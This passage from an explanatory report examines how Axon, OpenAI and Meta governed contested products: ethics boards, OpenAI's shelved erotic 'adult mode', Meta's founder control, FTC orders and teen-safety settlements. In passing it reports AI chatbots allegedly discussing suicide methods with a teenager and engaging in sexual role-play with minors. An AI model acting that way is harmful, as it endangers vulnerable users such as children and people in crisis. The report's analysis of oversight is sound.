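Axon also returned to facial recognition, which it had dropped on the board's advice. On December 3, 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a test in which up to 50 officers wore Axon body cameras with facial recognition, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition using Body Worn Video Cameras* (2025). The system looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and 724 others with serious criminal warrants. Officers on the street did not learn of matches, which staff analyzed later at the station, according to an Associated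 Press report in Sentinel Colorado.

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial early-stage research, not a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, that rules for overseeing it were clearer and that police wanted it. Axon had set the system to avoid false matches, even if it missed some people on the list, and a human would check every match. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the new council but did not say what the council had advised.

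Friedman, the former chair, told the Associated Press that a pilot was a good idea in principle but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evidence that the technology had improved. He said Axon had "found an agency willing to go ahead," but he thought neither the police nor a company selling to them should make this decision without local legislators.

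In 2019 the board left open whether facial recognition on body cameras could ever be acceptable, so the trial did not simply reverse its advice. The members wanted the technology to become far more accurate first, and to work equally well for people of different races and genders. They also wanted an open, democratic process before any jurisdiction adopted it. Axon says accuracy has improved, but it also told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. That suggests the system does not yet meet the board's condition of equal performance.

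The public had little say before the trial began. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on December 2, the day Axon and the police announced the trial. The commissioner later said police had failed to get approval for the trial, according to Biometric Update. Axon had declined to say who supplied the face-recognition software, but in April 2026 CBC News identified the supplier as Corsight AI. It also reported a "critical fault" outage and a possible extension of the trial (*Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026)). Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

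Competition does not fully explain Axon's decision. Its main rival, Motorola Solutions, said it too could put facial recognition on body cameras but had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. Motorola did not rule out doing so later.

### Choices in designing an ethics board

Axon's board had good information and respected members, yet it could not make Smith wait. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the choices a company faces when it sets up such a body: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it needs.

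An ethics board might advise directors, review product releases, check how the company manages risk or hear from whistleblowers. Axon's board concentrated on AI products still in development because its members lacked the time and expertise to review everything. The 2022 dispute exposed a gap in this arrangement, because the members had studied a police pilot but Smith announced a system for schools. A company can close that gap by agreeing to send a product back for review whenever its intended use changes substantially.

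The legal form affects whether anyone can enforce such an agreement. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an external board could be a separate nonprofit or company with a contract. Axon's outside members relied on the operating principles, and when they believed Axon had broken its promise to consult them, they protested and left. A separate organization with a contract might have been able to sue, although a lawsuit over a few weeks' notice would have been slow and expensive.

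Axon chose the first members after consulting some of them. Existing members then suggested and approved new ones, which gave the board some independence from Smith. By 2019 the board had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and offered another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, for a possible total of $15,000. For people with other careers, that was probably not enough to discourage them from resigning. But Axon had created the board and could replace it, which would end the members' say over appointments.

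Few boards of this kind make binding decisions. Meta's Oversight Board does for some content on Facebook and Instagram, while OpenAI's wellbeing council only advises. Schuett and colleagues mention the power to delay a release, which might have suited Axon better than a veto. If the board could have delayed the drone announcement by 30 days, members would have had time to explain their vote and examine the plan for schools, and Smith could still have gone ahead afterward. A right to delay would have been less useful in a dispute over whether the product should exist.

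An ethics board can also gain influence through the company's directors. Schuett and colleagues think its advice to directors works better when it can communicate with them directly, but directors must still be willing to act on the advice. Axon now says its new council gives directors insight into the responsible development of technology. That may be an improvement, at least formally, even though the council reviews only some products.

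The old board's power came mainly from publication, which Axon partly controlled. Members had signed agreements not to discuss products in development until Axon made them public. Axon had agreed to a public report on Project ION, but if Smith had pressed on in secret, members who resigned early might have been unable to explain why. He freed them to speak when he announced the drones. Axon now publishes an annual report on its new council's work. In 2024 it renamed the report the Responsible Innovation Report and expanded it to cover an internal team's work.

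Google's external AI council failed because of its membership before it could review anything. In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of experts to advise it on difficult questions about AI. Thousands of employees petitioned to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. Google had picked all the members itself without first finding out whether its staff would accept them.

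DeepMind Health, the medical division of Google's AI lab DeepMind, gave its outside reviewers a narrower job. From 2016 they examined how the company handled patient data, including data for Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to possible kidney injury. The reviewers, chaired by former British member of parliament Julian Huppert, published reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, they warned that DeepMind Health could gain too much power over its hospital customers. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team, and the review panel ended. The reviewers could publicly criticize DeepMind Health, but they could not stop its parent company from reorganizing it.

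## OpenAI's wellbeing council and the plan for erotic chat

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, named a council of outside experts on wellbeing in October 2025. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The experts later objected, and OpenAI told them it would go ahead anyway, but more than a year after the announcement it has not launched the feature. Axon's advisers published their reasons for opposing Taser drones, whereas the public learned of the OpenAI advisers' objections from the Wall Street Journal. Much of the rest of the story comes from unnamed people who spoke to that paper or to the Financial Times.

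### A council and an announcement on the same day

By then OpenAI knew that some users formed intense bonds with ChatGPT. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt the chatbot understood them as no person ever had, according to the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

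OpenAI introduced the council on October 14. Its members study subjects such as children's use of media, digital mental health care and the design of technology. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), their role is to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI. The company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings. Some of the experts had already advised it informally on parental controls, helping it choose which to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress.

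OpenAI keeps the final say, writing on the same page, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Of the options for an ethics board that came up in Axon's case, OpenAI had chosen the one with the least power to bind the company.

Hours later Altman posted on X that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." He wrote that in December the company would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults" (quoted in EMARKETER's *Well-being meets Wild West*). The Journal later reported that the post surprised OpenAI's employees and frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had met in person the week before, so OpenAI had at least one chance to ask its members about the plan, but it is not public whether anyone raised it at that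 meeting.

OpenAI had already raised the idea in May 2024, when it said in a document that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly" let users generate erotica and other adult material in age-appropriate contexts. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said the company was not trying to create AI pornography (Michigan Public, 2024).

On a podcast in August 2025, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, though one might have increased growth or revenue at the expense of the company's long-term goal. His October post did not flatly contradict this, since erotic text is a milder product than an avatar, but the commercial attraction was similar. The Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that his announcement came amid reports that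 people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

### The council's objections and Altman's case

OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, which it called adult mode, in January 2026, three months after the public had heard of the plan. The members objected unanimously, according to the Journal, though accounts differ on whether they formally voted or all spoke against it. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach." The company had already told the council that it planned to proceed despite such concerns, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report.

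Altman had defended the plan in October in response to outside critics. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared erotic chat to R-rated films, which society lets adults watch but keeps from children. He argued that giving people a lot of freedom in how they use AI was part of the company's mission. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he also promised OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis.

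This argument has some merit. Adults can legally buy erotic novels, and a company that refuses to write one for them is imposing its taste on very many people. Refusing may also protect them less than it seems to, because smaller, less closely watched companies already sell erotic chatbots.

The comparison with films answers the council's worry about minors better than its worry about dependence. Unlike a film, a chatbot can reply, remember what a user said last month, adapt to it and be available every night. Even perfect age checks would not protect a lonely adult from becoming dependent on one. The businessman Mark Cuban raised both worries in October. He did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough," and he thought nobody yet knew how addictive such chatbots might be.

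*OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Altman himself has described emotional overreliance on AI as "really common" among young people. It is much less clear how often erotic chat would cause it in adults. In a September 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults, nearly one in three said they had been in an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, but the survey came from a counseling business, and such a relationship need not be harmful. The council's warning was an informed judgement about a product nobody had yet studied at this scale.

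### How many minors might get in

OpenAI's software estimates whether people are over 18 from the way they use ChatGPT. The Journal reported that it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults at one point, and that around 100 million people under 18 use the chatbot every week. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats both figures. At that error rate, the software would classify about 12 million minors as adults.

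That calculation assumes that the 12% rate, which OpenAI may have since reduced, holds for all 100 million and that the software is the only barrier. Business Today (2026) reports that adult mode would probably have required users to verify that they were over 18. If that check had caught nine out of ten of the misclassified minors, 1.2 million would have remained. The 12 million also includes many who could have opened an erotic chat but would never have tried. The software probably misclassifies 17-year-olds more often than 13-year-olds, since older teenagers' conversations look more like an adult's.

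The number would be higher if it included teenagers who get access by imitating an adult or borrowing a parent's account. A test on ordinary users won't measure how often that works. A tenth of the headline figure would still be more than a million children.

The Financial Times gave a different number, an error rate of over 10%. The Next Web takes this to mean that the software might misclassify about one in ten users of any age. Such a rate would be a poor measure of how many minors get through. If a service had 900 adults and 100 minors, and its software mistook 98 adults for minors and 2 minors for adults, it would be wrong about 10% of its users but let in only 2% of the minors. OpenAI could shift its software's errors in that direction by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a child, but many more adults would then have to prove their age.

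OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but they don't show that the standard is good enough for this use. An error rate that is tolerable for deciding who can use a homework helper can be far too high for deciding who can see erotica.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Inside the company, Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had spoken out against adult mode, according to people who talked to the Journal. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

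OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she told the Journal, in a statement that also appears in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. According to TechSpot, OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

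Her denial and the company's explanation are on the record, but reports that she opposed adult mode rely on unnamed sources. No public evidence settles whether the complaint against her was well founded. The order of events is equally consistent with retaliation and with a personnel case that happened to involve a critic.

Either way, OpenAI lost a senior opponent of the plan in the same month that it briefed the council. Executives usually know more about a product than outside advisers and can object earlier. But they depend on the company for their jobs, so colleagues who see a critic leave may keep their own doubts to themselves, whatever the real reason for her departure.

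### From delay to indefinite hold

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported on March 9 that the company had postponed it again in early March. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users," such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. According to the statement in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

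The Journal published its story about the council after that delay. OpenAI then still described a coming text-only product, which its spokesperson called smut rather than pornography.

By March 26 OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments." When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add," according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

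### Why OpenAI held back

Reporters have offered at least eight explanations, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Explanation | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| The council | OpenAI's wish to study emotional attachment first | The unanimous objection in January |
| Staff dissent | OpenAI's denial that Beiermeister's dismissal was connected | Employees' doubts, including hers |
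| Faulty age checks | OpenAI's claim to meet industry standards | Error rates of about 12% and over 10% |
| Illegal or abusive content | Nothing specific | Trouble filtering out incest, bestiality and child abuse |
| Lawsuits and regulators | At least eight suits over users' deaths, and a federal inquiry | No direct link to the delay |
| Investors' doubts | Nothing specific | Complaints of high risk for little gain |
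| Press coverage | The timing of the Journal's story | No direct link to the delay |
| Business priorities | OpenAI's statement in March, and other products it cut that month | Investors' preference for business tools |

The best-documented explanation for the indefinite hold is a change in business priorities. In the same week, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its app for making AI videos, and scaled back a shopping feature. Axios argues that business customers offered a clearer source of revenue than erotic chat did. But a company would rather announce a change of priorities than admit it could not make a product safe. Erotic text also probably needs far less computing power than video, so dropping it would have freed up less.

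Technical problems seem a likely cause of the earlier delays. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and reversing that training proved difficult. When engineers used data with sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's account of the Financial Times report. The age-prediction software did not begin rolling out worldwide until January 2026, a month after the original launch date for erotic chat. These problems could have delayed the launch even if no one at OpenAI had changed their mind about whether erotic chat was a good idea.

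Investors could press harder than the council because OpenAI needed their money. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors wondered why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside," and according to The Next Web, this objection may have been decisive. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had given investors a recent warning. Its users had made sexual images of real people, including minors, and some places had banned it, TechSpot reported. Malmendier and Tate found that the need for outside money restrains overconfident chief executives, and it may have done so here.

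The lawsuits are public, and OpenAI listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. But the lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman announced the feature two months after the Raine family sued. Staff dissent is harder to judge. Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and others worried about compulsive use and increasingly extreme content. One former senior employee, who told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family," said the issue had contributed to their decision to leave.

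The council's advice alone did not stop the plan, since OpenAI heard it in January and kept working toward a launch for about two more months. Yet the research that OpenAI now says it must do first concerns emotional attachment, the harm the members warned about. They may have eventually persuaded someone, or emotional attachment may have been the most respectable reason available. The council probably gained influence once the Journal published the council's views, because investors and the families' lawyers could then read that experts chosen by OpenAI had warned it.

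OpenAI's board has a committee that can halt a model's release, but The Next Web identifies only staff, advisers and investors as opponents of adult mode.

### The plan since March 2026

OpenAI has neither launched adult mode nor canceled it. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still refused requests for explicit erotica, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). There was no sign of a launch by early December.

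The council may have shrunk. Engadget counted eight members in March, while OpenAI's page listed six by June. The page gives no reason for the difference, and connecting it with adult mode would be a guess.

In August OpenAI tightened its rules for younger users with ChatGPT for Teens, a version for people aged 13 to 17 that restricts romantic and sexual conversations. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) says the company enrolls every minor it can detect, so a teenager its software mistakes for an adult can still get the ordinary version. Teenagers it does detect may not be adequately protected either. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version in October and found that its protections did not work as promised.

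## Meta: a founder whom shareholders cannot outvote

Investors' doubts helped hold up OpenAI's erotic chat, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Investors have much less say at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, is chairman and chief executive, and he casts most of the votes in every shareholder election. Regulators and shareholders have tried for years to restrain him. Their lawsuits have made public internal records of how Meta settled two disputes over products that teenagers used.

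### The arithmetic of control

Meta has dual-class shares. Class A shares, which anyone can buy on the stock exchange, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns 13 that carry ten votes each, while the other 87 carry one vote each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%, with 13% of the shares.

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, lists about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares. Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares, which gives him 60.8% of the votes, though he holds only about 13.5% of all the shares.

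A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, while everyone else's carry one, needs just over one eleventh of the shares (9.1%) for a majority of the votes. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them. Zuckerberg could therefore sell about 110 million shares, almost a third of his holding, and still outvote everyone else combined.

If he sold more than that, other shareholders would need two annual meetings to replace most of the board. Once Class B shares carry less than half of the votes, Meta's charter divides the directors into three groups and puts only one group up for election each year. Shareholders could then remove directors between elections only for cause.

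As a controlled company, Meta is exempt from the usual rule on independent directors but has chosen to follow it. Eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 count as independent, and one of them, the former diplomat Robert Kimmitt, can call board meetings and add items to the agenda. The independent directors also assess Zuckerberg's performance each year. They have the formal power to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

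### What the other shareholders want

In May 2026 shareholders voted on a proposal that Meta phase in one vote per share, perhaps over seven years. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows 1.31 billion votes for the proposal (26.5%) and 3.65 billion against. Zuckerberg had about 3.42 billion votes. If he cast all of them against the proposal, other shareholders cast only 0.23 billion votes against it, and 85% of their votes were in favor.

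Meta does not publish results by class of share, so outsiders must estimate them by this kind of subtraction. The newsletter corpgov did so for the whole 2026 ballot in *Meta AGM Results*. Supporters of equal votes put outside support at 88% in 2025, and at 84% in 2024 according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The pension investor Railpen, which did not sponsor the proposal, also concluded in its *PRE-declaration* (2026) that the proposal had probably won a majority of independent shareholders in 2025.

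The same subtraction gives a more surprising result for other items on the ballot. The last column is based on the assumption that Zuckerberg always voted as the board recommended.

| Item on the May 2026 ballot | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87% |
| Move to one vote per share | 26.5% | 85% |
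| Publish results by class of share | 20.1% | 65% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 79% |

Other shareholders want the power to outvote Zuckerberg, but most of them also want him to stay. Few supported the two proposals closest to the product disputes at Meta. Some may have cared about child safety but thought, roughly as the board told them, that another report would be useless. Still, equal votes per share would give power to investors who have shown more interest in pay and voting rights than in chatbots.

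In *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion*, Andrew Behar (2026) writes that a 2021 shareholder proposal on how Meta governs content won 63.1% of independent votes, but 19% of all votes once Zuckerberg's were included. Behar leads As You Sow, the group that filed the proposal.

The 2026 proposal on voting rights would have passed with about 70% if each share carried one vote. Even if it had passed, it would only have asked the directors to act. The board opposed it, arguing that the share structure lets managers focus on the long term and that studies have found such structures do not hurt performance. Goshen and Hamdani defend founders on similar grounds, but they had in mind a founder who needs time to prove an idea, and Facebook is more than twenty years old.

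### A privacy committee with no power over products

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, tried to limit Zuckerberg's control over user privacy. In 2012 Facebook, as the company was then called, accepted an FTC order not to mislead users about privacy. In 2018 reporters revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. The FTC accused the company of breaking the order, and in July 2019 they agreed on a $5 billion penalty and a stricter twenty-year order. The new order took effect in April 2020, after a judge approved the settlement.

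The company had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. The FTC said in its press release that this would remove Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions affecting users' privacy. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out what the committee can do.

The full board can appoint or remove a member of the privacy committee only if a separate nominating committee, also made up of independent directors, recommends it. The nominating committee also makes the final decision on whether a director is independent. Its chair in 2026, Peggy Alford, was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Zuckerberg and his wife, from 2017 to 2019. Meta's board counts her as independent. A tie like this can make independence hard to judge, though it doesn't show that she favors Zuckerberg.

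Shareholders need two thirds of all votes to remove a privacy committee member for good-faith work on the committee, even if they give another reason as a pretext. Directors who sit only on the nominating committee do not have this protection. Zuckerberg is about 328 million votes short of two thirds, so he could not easily remove a member this way. The investment companies BlackRock and FMR, the parent of Fidelity, hold fewer votes than that combined. But Meta's directors stand for election every year, and the rule does not require Zuckerberg to vote to re-elect anyone.

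The privacy committee must meet at least four times a year. Each quarter, managers brief it on the state of the privacy program, compliance with the order and serious privacy risks. It also meets an outside assessor without managers in the room. The company chooses the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must approve the choice. The assessor must report every two years for twenty years on whether the program works and where it is weak, and may not rely mainly on what managers say.

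Before it launches a new or changed product, the company must review the risks to users' personal information. If the risk is serious, or the product is aimed at minors, it must also write a statement listing the risks, the safeguards and any known safeguards it decided not to adopt, with its reasons. Zuckerberg and the assessor receive summaries each quarter. The order gives the committee no right to reject the product.

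The company needs the committee's consent to remove the officers who run the privacy program or to dismiss the assessor. This gives those officers some protection if they write an unwelcome report. OpenAI's internal critics of erotic chat did not have that protection.

Every quarter, Zuckerberg must certify to the FTC that the privacy program meets the order's requirements and that the company has fixed or disclosed every serious breach it knows of. Every year, he must also certify that the company complies with the order as a whole. He may rely only on his own knowledge, written assurances from the staff responsible and certain internal reports. A false statement can bring civil or criminal penalties, according to Mondaq's *FTC Unfriends Facebook*. The certifications make it harder for him to claim he didn't know about a violation, but he could truthfully certify that staff followed the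 required review process even if the product they reviewed was harmful.

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) called the committee "largely powerless" because it could not veto any decision by management. Chopra pointed out that its members owed their legal duty to shareholders, not users, and that Zuckerberg could in effect choose the directors who nominated them. He compared the order to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them.

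Chopra also thought the FTC had investigated Zuckerberg too little before releasing him and other executives from claims over past violations of the 2012 order. The majority commissioners had cited no deposition of any officer or director. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, would also have preferred to sue both the company and Zuckerberg. The FTC's chairman defended the deal as a faster way to get results than a lawsuit.

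Chopra was right about the veto, but he may have undervalued the paperwork. Shareholders who sue over the duty of oversight need evidence such as a dated document that records a risk and a rejected safeguard. But such a document helps only after the launch, and only if someone outside the company gets to read it.

Little is publicly known about the committee's work. By 2025 Meta called it the privacy and product compliance committee. It met three times that year before the board merged it with the audit committee in June, and the resulting audit and privacy committee met five times in the rest of the year. Its three members now oversee Meta's privacy, accounts, taxes, auditors, cybersecurity, generative AI and the wellbeing of young users. The order allows this wider role, but the members have less time for any one product.

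The FTC later tried to give an outsider the missing veto over new products. In May 2023 it accused Meta of violating the 2020 order, citing weaknesses the outside assessor had found, and proposed barring new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied. The veto would have depended on the state of the whole program rather than the dangers of each product. Meta denied the accusations and challenged the FTC's power to rewrite the order.

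### The Oversight Board and the limits of binding decisions

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, is made up of outside experts in fields such as law, journalism and human rights. They decide whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta has promised to carry out these decisions unless doing so would break the law. The privacy committee has no such promise from Meta. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, but Meta may refuse them.

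In 2021, the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's account but objected that the company had set no end date. It gave Facebook six months to decide on a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The board does not decide whether Meta should release a chatbot or an image filter. Someone can appeal to it over a post that a product helped to create, but only after the product has been released.

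The Oversight Board also cannot stop Meta from changing the rules that it interprets, so Meta risks little by letting it make final decisions on individual posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its policy on hateful speech. Three months later, when the changes were already in force, the board criticized Meta for announcing them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure," according to a shareholder proposal that Meta printed in its proxy statement.

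### Cosmetic-surgery filters

In 2019, Instagram users could apply filters that mimicked the effects of cosmetic surgery on their faces. After public criticism, the company temporarily banned them that autumn. The account of what happened next comes from a complaint that Massachusetts filed against Meta in October 2023, parts of which became public the following month.

According to the complaint, Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president responsible for product design, proposed in November 2019 that the company make its ban on the filters permanent. Outside experts had warned that the filters could harm young people's view of their own bodies, and several senior colleagues supported the proposal. Zuckerberg rejected it in April 2020, writing that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing they were harmful. Stewart replied that she would respect the decision but thought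 it was wrong, given the risks.

Zuckerberg's position had some merit. Many users of such filters were adults, who can also buy makeup or real surgery, and researchers had little direct evidence about this kind of filter. When the complaint became public, Meta answered that every major social platform and phone camera offered filters, and that it banned any that directly promoted cosmetic surgery.

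The dispute was about which side had the burden of proof. Stewart wanted the company to keep the filters off Instagram unless it had reason to think them safe, while Zuckerberg wanted evidence of harm before he would ban them. When a product is new, the side that has to supply the data usually loses, because good studies take years. The staff and experts could advise Zuckerberg, but he set the standard of evidence and judged whether they had met it.

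A ban for minors only would have addressed much of his objection, but it would have required a reliable way to tell users' ages, which the company did not have.

### AI companions open to minors

In early 2024, Meta released AI chatbots that could act as companions. Internal messages about the chatbots became public on January 26, 2026, in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages.

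Safety staff objected to romantic and sexual role-play because adults might create chatbots that posed as minors, and because minors might have romantic conversations with chatbots. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as under-18s. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block such chatbots because they sexualize minors.

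Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on this point. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance and to block "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers.

Zuckerberg otherwise disagreed with the staff about how strict to be. According to a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, he wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed." He also wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about sex.

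The disagreement over parental controls is the most damaging to Zuckerberg. In March 2024 two employees discussed a push by staff to let parents turn the chatbots off. One wrote that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision," meaning that the managers of Meta's generative AI products had resisted, saying Zuckerberg had already decided. According to the messages, staff were also working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use.

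Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach was unwise. He feared that sexual conversations might become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." He said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage ones for romance. That is a fair reading of the February message, but it does not answer the claim about parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports a Meta representative's reply that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. That gives parents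 less control than being able to turn the chatbots off.

The filing contained no message that Zuckerberg wrote himself. The evidence that he refused parental controls is second-hand at best, because it comes from an employee who reported what managers had said about his decision. The managers may have described it accurately, or they may have exaggerated a passing remark because citing him would end the argument. A court that heard from the people involved could test this better than a reader of selected messages can.

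The second possibility would not be much more reassuring. At a company where nobody can overrule the founder, a manager can stop a safety proposal by saying that the founder has decided, without having to prove it. Staff could have asked Zuckerberg directly or gone to the directors. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that anyone took the dispute to the board. The FTC's order probably required a written privacy review, since minors would use the product, but that review concerns personal information and would not have had to consider sexual role-play.

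Meta changed course after reporters tested the chatbots and obtained its rules. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of all ages. That August Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the passage was a mistake and that it was changing its policies. It announced parental controls in October. In January 2026, nearly two years after staff had asked for a way to turn the chatbots off, it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version with those controls was ready.

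### The shareholders' privacy suit

Shareholders had meanwhile sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers over the earlier privacy failures, alleging that the defendants had let Facebook violate the FTC's 2012 order. They sought to recover more than $8 billion for the company, to cover the $5 billion penalty and other costs. Their case under the duty of oversight was stronger than most suits about risky products because the company had a specific legal order to obey.

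The trial opened in Delaware in July 2025. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. In November they announced that the defendants' side would pay $190 million. A shareholder proposal in Meta's proxy statement calls this the second-largest settlement of its kind, after Boeing's.

The settlement payment was about 2% of what the shareholders had sought, and equal to a little over eight hours of Meta's revenue. Lawyers' fees come out of such a payment, and insurers often cover much of what directors owe. Because the case settled, the public did not hear Zuckerberg and his directors explain under oath what the board had known.

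In April 2026, after the settlement, Zuckerberg was still chairman and chief executive, and his Class B shares still had ten votes each. A settlement could hardly have changed his voting rights without his agreement, because he holds them as a shareholder and the suit was about his conduct as a director and officer.

### The states' settlement of up to $17.1 billion

State attorneys general won much more. They accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for young people and of misleading the public about the danger. Their case came to trial in August 2026, after Meta had lost other cases. In March a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, according to the investor coalition ICCR (2026), and a Los Angeles jury found it negligent in designing its platforms.

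On August 26, days into the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta will pay a guaranteed $12 billion. About $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules and comparable payments. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It settled separately with Texas for about $1 billion.

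The agreement sets limits on the products themselves. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*, lists the main ones, as California's attorney general described them:

- Users under 18 can spend two hours a day on the apps and cannot use them between midnight and 6 a.m.
- Meta must block notifications by default at night and during the school day.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalized for them.
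- Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content in less than half a day.
- Users under 18 cannot use cosmetic-surgery filters.

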